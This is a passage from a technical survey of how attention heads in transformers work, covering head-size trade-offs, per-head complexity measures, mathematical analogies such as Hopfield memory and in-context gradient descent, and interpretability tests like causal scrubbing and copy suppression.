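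Smaller heads are a poor substitute because a head of rank r uses only r directions of the candidate vectors, while the nearest vector depends on all d. With one layer, the number of heads needed grows at least as a power of d/r, and this power increases as the permitted error shrinks. If the error must be very small, the number grows exponentially with d − r. These bounds hold even with only two candidates, and they apply to the average error on randomly drawn vectors, so the failures aren't limited to a few contrived inputs.

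A second layer helps when there are two candidates. A random rank-one head picks the nearer one slightly more than half the time, and the second layer can take a majority vote across many such heads. This construction needs a number of heads proportional to d³, and Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank model of fixed size works for every number of candidates.

They also trained standard transformers to find the farthest of 16 vectors in 64 dimensions. One-layer models learned this accurately with full-rank heads but failed with 128 heads of rank 32, even though those layers had 64 times the parameters of a single full-rank head. The full-rank heads learned almost exactly the expected QK circuit, a large negative multiple of the identity. Low-rank models did better with more layers but remained well behind. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured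 Matrices* (2025) reports a similar failure on in-context regression, where a model must predict a number from examples in its prompt. Transformers of various sizes failed unless their head size was nearly as large as the input dimension.

Storing facts favours the opposite design. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, considers m items, each of which should attend to one particular other item whenever both are in the text. The pairs are arbitrary, so a layer has to store about m log m bits to be able to represent any set of them. The query and key matrices of all the heads have 2 × D × d_model entries, where D is the number of heads times the head size and d_model is the width of the stream. Up to constants, this gives

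D ≥ m log m / d_model

For 50,000 pairs and a stream of 768 dimensions, the right-hand side is about 1,000, compared with 12 × 64 = 768 in a layer of GPT-2 small. As with induction, this is only a rough guide because of the hidden constants.

Adler finds that it's better to divide D among many small heads, even though each item has only one target. When there are more items than dimensions, the items' vectors overlap, so a query meant for one target partly matches others. This interference grows with the number of pairs a head stores, and dividing the pairs among more heads reduces it. The division helps only because each head applies its own nonlinear function. If the layer just added the heads' scores, the small heads would be equivalent to one large head with all their queries and keys joined end to end.

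Most of Adler's proofs assume the layer uses the highest score from any head, which is easier to analyse than the softmax. In experiments with this rule, the best number of heads grew in proportion to m / d_model. Many small heads also had an advantage in a trained one-layer transformer that used GPT-2's embeddings and an ordinary softmax.

The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Finding the nearest vector requires one rule that uses every direction and works on vectors the model has never seen. Storing arbitrary pairs means storing many separate facts, each of which can fit in a few dimensions. Language models have to do both, since induction resembles the first task and skip-trigrams resemble the second. There's therefore no reason to expect one head size to be best for everything.

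Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2025), in *Beyond Parallelism*, offers a different argument for multiple heads. He treats each attention pattern as a graph whose edges carry information towards the last position, then averages the heads' graphs and applies the average repeatedly. In one example with three positions, one head carries information only from the first position to the second, and another only from the second to the third. Neither head alone can carry information from the first position to the third, but applying their average twice can.

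He measures how fast information reaches the end and its fidelity, meaning how much of the signal from the worst-served position arrives. Combined heads can't be faster than the fastest head, but they can have higher fidelity than any single head. In his main numerical example, two heads have a fidelity of 0.5 combined and 0.375 each alone. However, one of those heads moves information from a later position to an earlier one, which the mask in a language model prevents.

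The experimental support is also thin. He trained four-layer models with the same number of parameters and between 1 and 16 heads. On a task of shifting a sequence by one place, the average time to reach the end in the first layer fell from 27 steps with one head to about 3.6 with four or more. In the fourth layer it fell only from 43 steps with one head to 42 with sixteen. Combined heads often had higher fidelity than the best single head, but often lower fidelity on the task of copying a sequence. Neither task requires bringing the whole text to the last position, and copying requires no attention at all, since each position only has to output its own token. The graphs also leave out what the OV circuits do to the information, so they show possible routes but not whether the information arrives intact.

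### Measuring the complexity of a trained head

These results concern tasks, whereas a measure of a particular trained head's complexity has to start from the head's weights. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measures how precisely training had to set the weights, using the shape of the loss around their trained values. Counting the weights would not distinguish heads in the same layer, because they all have the same number.

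Hold the rest of the model fixed and vary only the head's weights. Let vol(t) be the volume of nearby settings that change the loss by less than t. The refined local learning coefficient is

λ = −lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ], as t approaches 0

In words, it measures how fast the region of good settings shrinks as the permitted change in the loss gets smaller. Each time that limit halves, specifying a good enough setting takes λ more bits. Three examples with two weights, a and b, show how it works:

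| Rise in loss near the trained weights | Settings with a rise below t | What remains when t halves | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | a disc of area πt | 50% | 1 |
| a² (b has no effect) | a strip of width 2√t | 71% | 1/2 |
| a⁴ (b has no effect) | a strip of width 2t^(1/4) | 84% | 1/4 |

A weight that has no effect adds nothing to λ, and a weight that does not need to be precise adds little. One can also compute the loss on a particular kind of text, such as code, to measure how much of the head's information concerns that kind.

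Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimate λ by sampling random weights near the trained ones, with a preference for low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

λ ≈ nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training texts, and β controls how strongly the sampling is weighted toward low loss. The method assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely during training. The researchers trust the ranking of the heads more than the values.

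They followed the coefficients through the training of a two-layer model without MLPs. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. Clustering the curves by shape recovered the types they had identified separately: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and "multigram" heads, which store common sequences of tokens, with or without gaps. Multigram heads are partly a leftover category, because every head that fitted no other type was given that label.

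In the second layer, the heads with the highest coefficients had memorised the most multigrams, while heads that followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, had low coefficients. A trained head's complexity is therefore quite different from the difficulty of its task. Induction is provably hard for one layer, yet the trained induction heads were among the simplest by this measure. A single layer can store skip-trigrams, but a head that stores many of them is complex.

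The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. The team predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and ablation supported the prediction. Removing the head did the most damage to the model's performance on repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters. In a simplified mathematical model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that the number of heads can also affect specialisation, with some heads moving further from their shared direction when there are more heads.

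Like ablation, the coefficient depends on the rest of the model. If later heads compensate for changes in a head, its coefficient will be low even if its behaviour is complicated. But tracking the coefficient during training can reveal changes that tests on the finished model miss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured each head's coefficient on text containing only simple multigrams, generated by a one-layer model. Late in training, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads fell on this text, suggesting that these heads were losing some of the simple sequences they had stored.

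Path patching indicated that, in their place, a second-layer head that matches brackets had come to depend on the first-layer heads when brackets were nested, but hardly at all when they weren't. K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers rose during the same period. One of the first-layer heads had stored unrelated sequences early in training, but by the end, removing it mainly damaged bracket matching.

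## Heads as averaging, memory lookup, gradient descent and interacting particles

A head's formula also resembles well-studied formulas from statistics, physics and optimisation. If the two match exactly, theorems about the older method apply to attention, and there is no need to examine a trained model's weights. How much this explains depends on which assumptions the match requires and whether trained heads satisfy them.

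### Kernel smoothing

Suppose several weather stations report temperatures and we want to estimate the temperature somewhere between them. Kernel smoothing averages the reports and gives nearby stations more weight. The function that turns a pair of points into a weight is called the kernel, written k. As Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out, the average that a head computes has the same form:

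r_i = Σ_j [ k(x_i, x_j) / Σ_l k(x_i, x_l) ] W_V x_j, with k(x_i, x_j) = exp(x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_k)

Here j and l run over the positions that the mask leaves visible. The formula is exact for every softmax head because it only renames the parts. It requires nonnegative weights, which the exponential guarantees.

A kernel in the strict sense is symmetric, so k(a, b) = k(b, a), and positive semi-definite. A head can ensure both properties by using the same matrix for queries and keys, but real heads use two different matrices. With a single shared matrix, each position's query equals its key, so if all keys have the same length, no other position can score higher than the reading position itself.

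Induction shows why this matters. Take "brown fox and brown", and suppose that each position holds its own token and the one before it. The simplest shared matrix that lets a present "brown" match a previous "brown" maps both to the same direction. Counting matches from the last "brown" gives:

| Position | Holds | Score, shared matrix | Score, separate matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown | brown, start marker | 1 | 0 |
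| fox | fox, brown | 1 | 1 |
| and | and, fox | 1 | 0 |
| brown | brown, and | 2 | 0 |

With separate matrices, the query can depend on the present token alone and the key on the previous token alone, which singles out "fox". Separate matrices also let a head detect mismatches. A shared matrix W gives W_QK = WᵀW, which has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the discordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku have mostly negative ones. Similarity is therefore a poor description of how those heads set their weights.

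Tsai and colleagues tested several kernels by training transformers on German–English translation (scored by BLEU, where higher is better) and on predicting Wikipedia text (scored by perplexity, where lower is better):

| Kernel | BLEU, separate | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product alone | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |
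| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Based on distance | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

The dot product alone can be negative, so its failure fits the theory. More surprisingly, sharing the matrix hardly changed performance. This is consistent with the induction example, because other parts of the model can compensate. In the text-prediction models, for instance, a separate factor for relative position could lower a token's attention to itself.

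A second prediction is that a model without position information cannot tell one word order from another, because a kernel smoother treats its inputs as a set. Removing all position information from the translation model reduced BLEU from 34.71 to 14.47. Removing it only from the masked attention layers reduced BLEU only slightly, to 34.49, because the mask gives each position a different set of tokens and so reveals their order.

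These experiments compare designs for small, older models and don't examine what any trained head does. More recently, *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of data points and averaged its attention weights over all heads in a layer. A standard clustering algorithm that used these averages as similarities grouped the points with 85% accuracy at the best choice of layers, compared with 74% when the model was prompted to group them itself. The attention weights therefore contain information about similarity, but averaging over heads hides which heads supply it.

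The main objection to the kernel description is that it permits almost any rule for the attention weights, so it doesn't predict which rule a particular head has learned. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel, meaning one that doesn't have to be symmetric or positive semi-definite.

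### Memory lookup

A Hopfield network is a model of memory from 1982. It stores a set of patterns, and when it receives a damaged or partial pattern, it changes that pattern step by step until it matches a stored one. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for vectors of real numbers. With the stored patterns as the columns of X and the current state ξ, one step is

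ξ′ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The number β controls how sharply the softmax favours the best match. Each step lowers, or at least does not raise, a quantity called the energy:

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ + constant

The gradient of E is ξ − X softmax(βXᵀξ), so subtracting it from ξ gives ξ′. The first term of the energy pulls the state towards stored patterns, and the second stops it from growing without limit.

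Suppose the memory holds the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the state starts at (0.8, 0.6). The state's dot products with the two patterns are 0.8 and 0.6.

| | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the first step | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| State after one step | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.98, 0.02) |
| State after two steps | (0.52, 0.48) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Where it settles | (0.5, 0.5) | very near (1, 0) |

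At low β the network returns the average of both patterns, regardless of which was closer. At high β it retrieves the closer one almost perfectly in a single step. For these two patterns the change happens at β = 2. With more patterns, the network can also settle near the average of several that resemble each other and differ from the rest. Ramsauer and colleagues call this a metastable state.

The Hopfield update becomes attention when the keys are the stored patterns, the query is the state, β is 1/√d_k, and the result is multiplied by a value matrix. The match is exact for one step if the values are computed from the keys. In a transformer, they are computed from the residual stream, which matters for some heads. For example, the induction head's key at "fox" contains "brown", while its value contains "fox". A memory that could return only a transformed key could not supply "fox", the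 word the head needs to copy. The attention weights still follow the Hopfield rule, but the head returns different information from the pattern it matched.

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one step brings the state close to a stored pattern if that pattern is well separated from the others, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. This matters for the analogy because a head runs only once before the next layer applies different matrices. They also proved that the number of random patterns a network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the guarantee is modest at the size of a real head. In one of their examples, with 75 dimensions and a failure probability of 0.001, their formula guarantees about 11 patterns. A classical Hopfield network of that size stores about 10 if small errors are allowed. The new network may store many more than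 the guarantee, but little can be inferred from exponential growth alone about how many patterns a head with 64 or 128 dimensions can store.

The Hopfield theory suggests sorting heads in trained transformers by the kind of state they produce. Ramsauer and colleagues report that heads in the first layers mostly average over all positions, while heads in higher layers mostly average over subsets. This can only be a tendency, since previous-token heads in the first layer attend almost entirely to one position. A head's attention pattern also shows how widely it attends, without any theory of memory. The Hopfield account offers a reason why attention might fall into these types, but it doesn't predict which tokens a given head will retrieve.

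### Gradient descent

In-context learning includes learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that attention layers train a small model on these examples during the forward pass.

The simplest case is linear regression. The prompt gives N pairs (x_i, y_i), and the inner model predicts y = Wx. Its loss is

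L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖W x_i − y_i‖²

Gradient descent changes W a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With a step size η, one step changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ_i (W x_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

If W starts at zero, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x)

The right-hand side is attention without a softmax. The query is x, the keys are the x_i, the values are the y_i, and the scores are dot products. One head can therefore carry out the step if each position holds an input and its label together, as (x_i, y_i). Up to a sign that a later matrix can reverse, its circuits are

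W_QK = [ I 0 ; 0 0 ] and W_OV = (η/N) [ 0 0 ; W −I ]

The QK circuit compares inputs without using their labels. The OV circuit reads the inner model's current error, W x_i − y_i, and writes it where the label is stored.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so that the right answer is always twice the input, and η = 0.2. For the input 3, the head computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. One step of ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, since it takes W from 0 to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1. The head also updates the examples, replacing the labels 2 and 4 with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which brings the prediction to 4.5, and further layers take it towards 6.

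To test whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of softmax-free attention on random regression problems with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. The layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and it failed in the same way when inputs were larger than in training. The trained weights also matched the constructed ones, which is much stronger evidence than agreement on outputs. After a rescaling that leaves the layer's function unchanged, averaging the two sets of weights did not increase the loss.

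Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, which makes the loss fall at more similar rates in different directions. But the simple averaging test no longer worked for five layers with separate weights.

These results show that training can find gradient descent, but the architecture makes that likely because a single linear attention layer can compute little besides sums of values weighted by dot products. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a step of gradient descent is optimal for one such layer. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues showed in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the optimal transformer takes a step whose size differs between directions.

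The match is worse with the standard softmax. One softmax head could not equal a step of gradient descent, but two came closer. For small scores s, a softmax weight is roughly (1 + s)/N, and a head whose scores have the opposite sign has weights of roughly (1 − s)/N. Subtracting the second from the first removes the unwanted constant and leaves 2s/N. The trained heads' QK circuits showed a similar cancellation, so this is another case where two heads have to be interpreted together.

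Real prompts also put inputs and labels at different positions. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them in this way, a two-layer model learned to match one step of gradient descent, not two. The first layer appeared to copy each label next to its input, and the second then took the step. The first layer does the same kind of copying for an induction head.

### The dispute over language models

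All these models were trained only on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) stress that showing that some weights carry out gradient descent does not show that training on ordinary text produces such weights. They tested whether it does, mainly on LLaMA-7B.

One objection is that, at LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weak because many pairs of query and key matrices give the same QK circuit, including pairs without any zeros. von Oswald and colleagues require only the matrix products to match.

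The order of the examples provides better evidence. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of classifying news articles in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied far more across orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with versions of gradient descent that depend on order. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, but not a masked approximation. In a language model, an early example can't be updated using later ones, so the result of several masked steps can depend on the order.

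Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on four classification tasks, using one to eight examples. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and the two methods favoured different tokens. On the news task, fine-tuning reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 0.69. Shen and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt may help the model recognise a task it already knows.

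That comparison tests whether in-context learning resembles updating the language model's own weights. Von Oswald and colleagues derived a narrower claim, about an inner model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this inner model by fine-tuning one layer's value matrix and found a gap there too, but they could not search every place an inner model might be. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

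*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that softmax transformers may learn to classify in context by a kernel form of gradient descent. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that models of any architecture must learn to adapt to their context if they are trained to predict the next token. Their experiments use synthetic data and don't test for gradient descent, but their argument implies that in-context learning alone isn't evidence of a hidden optimiser. Rival explanations rely on induction heads or on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task.

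### Interacting particles

In a Hopfield network the query moves and the stored patterns stay still. In a transformer without a mask, every token is both a query and a stored pattern, so they all move at once. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens as particles and depth as time. Normalisation keeps each vector at length 1, which places it on a sphere, and the tokens then move according to

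dx_i/dt = P_i ( Σ_j A_ij x_j ), with A_ij = exp(β x_i · x_j) / Σ_l exp(β x_i · x_l)

P_i removes the part of the movement that points along x_i, so the token slides over the surface instead of leaving it.

Suppose two tokens on a circle, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each attend equally to both positions. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and removing the part along the first token leaves (0, 0.5). Adding this to the first token and rescaling the result to length 1 turns that token 27 degrees towards the second. The second token turns equally far towards the first, so the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to 37. Another step reduces it to about 3 degrees.

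The general theorem, which Geshkovski and colleagues credit to earlier work, is that all tokens eventually converge to a single point in three or more dimensions, for any β and almost any starting arrangement. It assumes a drastically simplified transformer with continuous depth, identical layers, no MLPs and no mask. Each layer has one head, whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity.

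Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, random starting points almost surely all lie in one half of the sphere. A token at the edge of the group then moves inward, because it moves towards an average of the tokens with positive weights. This works for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. If the value matrix were minus the identity, tokens would move away from those they attended to. The earlier *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) showed that the kind of limit depends on the value matrix's eigenvalues.

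Eventual collapse may also take far more layers than any model has. Once the tokens are fairly close, the remaining gap provably shrinks at a rate of at least 1/(2n e^(2β)) for n tokens. For 500 tokens and β = 5, this minimum is about one part in 22 million per unit of time, which corresponds to roughly one layer. The real rate can be much higher. In simulations, the tokens quickly formed several clusters, which then merged much more slowly. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, analyses these long-lived intermediate states and finds that the type of normalisation changes the speed of clustering.

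The intermediate states more plausibly describe a useful model. If all positions in a next-token model ended with the same vector, the model would make the same prediction at every position. Complete clustering is the same kind of failure as the rank collapse that Dong and colleagues proved for attention without skip connections.

Geshkovski and colleagues looked for evidence in a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, an older language model that uses the same weights in every layer. They ran it on one paragraph from Wikipedia and measured the dot product between every pair of tokens. Over the 24 layers, more and more of the dot products approached 1, and running the model for 48 layers strengthened the effect. This fits the theory, even though ALBERT has MLPs and many heads. But they tested only one paragraph, and ALBERT's repeated layers satisfy one of the theory's least realistic assumptions.

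Recent work suggests that tokens may not always end up in a single cluster. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) simulated masked attention with 200 layers and found that tokens gathered at two opposite points. The same happened with grouped-query attention, used in Llama 3, where several heads share keys and values. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) develops a theory in which training lets tokens leave their clusters near the final layers. This would explain how a model could use clustering in its middle layers and still make different predictions at different positions.

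### What each analogy covers

The four analogies differ in how much of the model they describe and in what they imply about its weights:

| Analogy | What it describes | Main condition for an exact match | What it implies about a head's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | one head | a softmax | nothing specific |
| Hopfield memory | one head, for one step | values computed from keys | a link between values and keys, which real heads need not have |
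| Gradient descent | one head per step, or a stack for several | no softmax, with input and label at one position | particular QK and OV circuits |
| Interacting particles | a whole stack | identity matrices in every layer, no MLPs | nothing, since it assumes the weights |

Of the four analogies, only gradient descent makes a prediction about learned weights that one could check head by head. But a single step of gradient descent is hard to distinguish from averaging. Starting from W = 0, the model's output after one step is a sum of labels, each weighted by how well its input matches the query, which von Oswald and colleagues recognise as a form of kernel smoothing. A head that copies labels from similar examples would have much the same circuits.

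Gradient descent and label copying should differ in later layers. A second step of gradient descent would transfer the remaining errors, 1 and 2 in the earlier example, whereas a second round of label copying would transfer the original labels, 2 and 4. In a language model, one could look for heads that read an example's error instead of its label, then change that error and check whether the final prediction changes as it would under gradient descent.

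## Testing how much behaviour an account of the heads explains

Gradient descent is one proposed explanation of how language models learn from their prompts. Researchers have tested an older explanation, induction heads, much more thoroughly.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, comparing its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the gain from context is 0.4.

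In models of every size with more than one layer, most of this gain appeared during a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. Changes to the architecture that shifted one also shifted the other. This suggests a link, but other parts of the model may change at the same time. Ablation gave stronger evidence, because removing induction heads reduced the gain. That causal evidence covers small attention-only models, while the evidence for larger models with MLPs was correlational.

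The measure also gives odd results, since ablating most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Suppose we remove a head that helps with ordinary prediction. The early loss might rise from 3.0 to 3.3, but the late loss only from 2.6 to 2.7, because by then the model can predict many of the same tokens from the context. The measured gain then grows from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the model is worse at both positions.

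### Function-vector heads

In-context learning more often means the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples of it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether induction heads or function-vector heads are responsible for this ability. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a function-vector head might add a vector to the residual stream that means something like "give the opposite".

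They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the head's average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for the same task and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

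The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than roughly 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing many induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too, and an experimenter could attribute the resulting damage to the wrong kind of head.

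To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations that removed one kind of head but spared the top 2% of the other. They removed between 1 and 20% of all heads, replacing each head's output with its average. They then tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt:

| Measure | Removing induction heads | Removing function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy, models above 1 billion parameters | about as harmful as removing random heads | much more harmful |
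| Gain from the 50th to the 500th token, models above 345 million | more harmful | less harmful |

In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, and the difference grew with model size. When the researchers removed induction heads without sparing those that were also function-vector heads, accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. Most of that drop apparently came from removing heads that scored highly on both measures.

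The 2022 and 2025 results are compatible because induction heads contribute more to the improvement in prediction over a long text, while function-vector heads contribute more to learning a task from examples.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures a causal effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage, but didn't remove it, by choosing the heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another. The finding about induction heads doesn't depend on this advantage, since removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

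In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed in the other direction. Learning induction may help heads develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may be polysemantic and carry out both mechanisms. The second explanation is harder to reconcile with the damage from removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. A more direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

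All 12 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the balance between the two kinds could be different in current models.

### Causal scrubbing

Removing a head tests whether it matters, but an account of induction also specifies what each head reads and from which position. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a way to test all these claims together. The researcher writes the account as a diagram of which computations matter and what each one represents. The method then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the account implies that doing so makes no difference.

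Suppose a model answers "yes" if either of the first two numbers in a list is greater than 3. According to the account, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and the third number is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), we can replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both inputs. Anything irrelevant under the account can come from any input. The method makes all these replacements at once and measures how well the model still performs.

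Redwood Research prefers swapped activations to zeros or averages because later layers may need even an irrelevant component's output to have its usual size and variation, which zeros and averages remove. Calling a component "irrelevant" here means only that its output carries no useful information about this particular input.

The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Each test text ended in a token after which induction is often useful. The model's loss on these texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the outputs of its two induction heads were replaced with their outputs on unrelated texts. An account's score is the percentage of this 0.053 difference that it recovers.

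In the standard account, the induction heads' queries and values come only from token embeddings, and their keys come only from a previous-token head. The team tested each claim separately, then all three together, and revised the account several times:

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also uses what first-layer heads move, on average, from the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
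| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| As above, but leaves four first-layer heads as they are for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads, for queries, as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| As above, with exceptions for the previous-token head, such as at quotation marks | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

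So even in this tiny model, induction uses much more than the two-step mechanism. Some of the people behind the 2022 paper guessed the result of the first experiment roughly correctly when the team described the setup to them.

A higher score does not always mean a better account. The account in the fourth row scores highest partly because it is less specific. An account that left the whole model unchanged would score 100% without explaining anything.

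In every row, the joint score, given last, is within two percentage points of the product of the other three scores. For the standard account, that product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The method doesn't guarantee this pattern, but if it held for larger circuits, an account with 26 parts that each scored 97% would score only 45% as a whole.

An incomplete account can also pass the test. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can score an account too highly when the account omits components that counteract others, such as the negative name mover heads in the indirect object identification circuit.

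The percentages are also hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that he could not tell whether such scores indicate accounts that are basically wrong or mostly right with minor gaps. He suggested judging explanations by how useful they are, for instance in constructing inputs that make the model fail. He eventually concluded that very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models are infeasible, and that the team should not have tried to produce them.

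### One head on general text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives some grounds for more optimism. It studies head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative movers, which lower the logit of the correct name in the indirect object task. The study found that this is one case of a more general behaviour. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

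The weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten whose logits the head's OV circuit lowers most when the head attends to it. The test of the QK circuit used the direction that predicts a token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token's own key was the best match in 95.7% of cases.

These calculations use idealised inputs, so the team also measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary web text the description covers. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, using two restrictions:

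1. From each attended position, keep only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the token at that position.
2. Keep contributions only from the 5% of earlier positions whose tokens the model is most inclined to predict next. Replace the others with their averages.

They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones by KL divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. With D for the average divergence,

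share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole direct effect removed)

If removing the head's direct effect gave a divergence of 0.10, and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the share explained would be 77%. The measured share was 76.9%. It was 81.1% with only the first restriction and 95.2% with only the second. The product of these two is 77.2%, so here too the joint result is close to the product.

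Other reasonable measures give different results. The share is 82% based on the change in average loss, but 45% based on the average size of the change on each token, regardless of direction. Errors can cancel in the first measure. If the simplified head raises the loss by 0.1 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another, the average change is zero but the average size is 0.1.

The baseline is also high, since the same two restrictions preserved over 50% of the effect of many other late heads, although none scored as high as head 10.7. In a stricter test, the team recomputed the head's attention using only the directions that predict each earlier token. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% once they allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

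So copy suppression is probably the head's main function, but the description doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly. The description also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of the head's influence on the loss. Up to half of the remaining influence passes through head 11.10, the other negative mover.

### Guarantees from compact proofs

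The tests so far measure average performance, so an account can score well and still fail badly on some inputs. A compact proof, like those for the toy models that find the largest of four numbers, gives a guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the central step as writing a verifier, a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's performance. If the verifier is proved correct, the guarantee holds even when the explanation is poor, but it will then be weak or require a long calculation.

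In those toy models, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to "compounding structureless errors". An explanation leaves a small remainder in each matrix, and these remainders have no pattern that a short proof could use.

Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 logits and the account omits 100 small terms, each of which could add 0.1 to the lead or subtract 0.1 from it. If their signs are random, the total will typically be about √100 × 0.1 = 1, which is too small to overturn the lead. But the proof has to cover the worst case, in which the terms together subtract 10, so it can't guarantee that the correct answer stays ahead.

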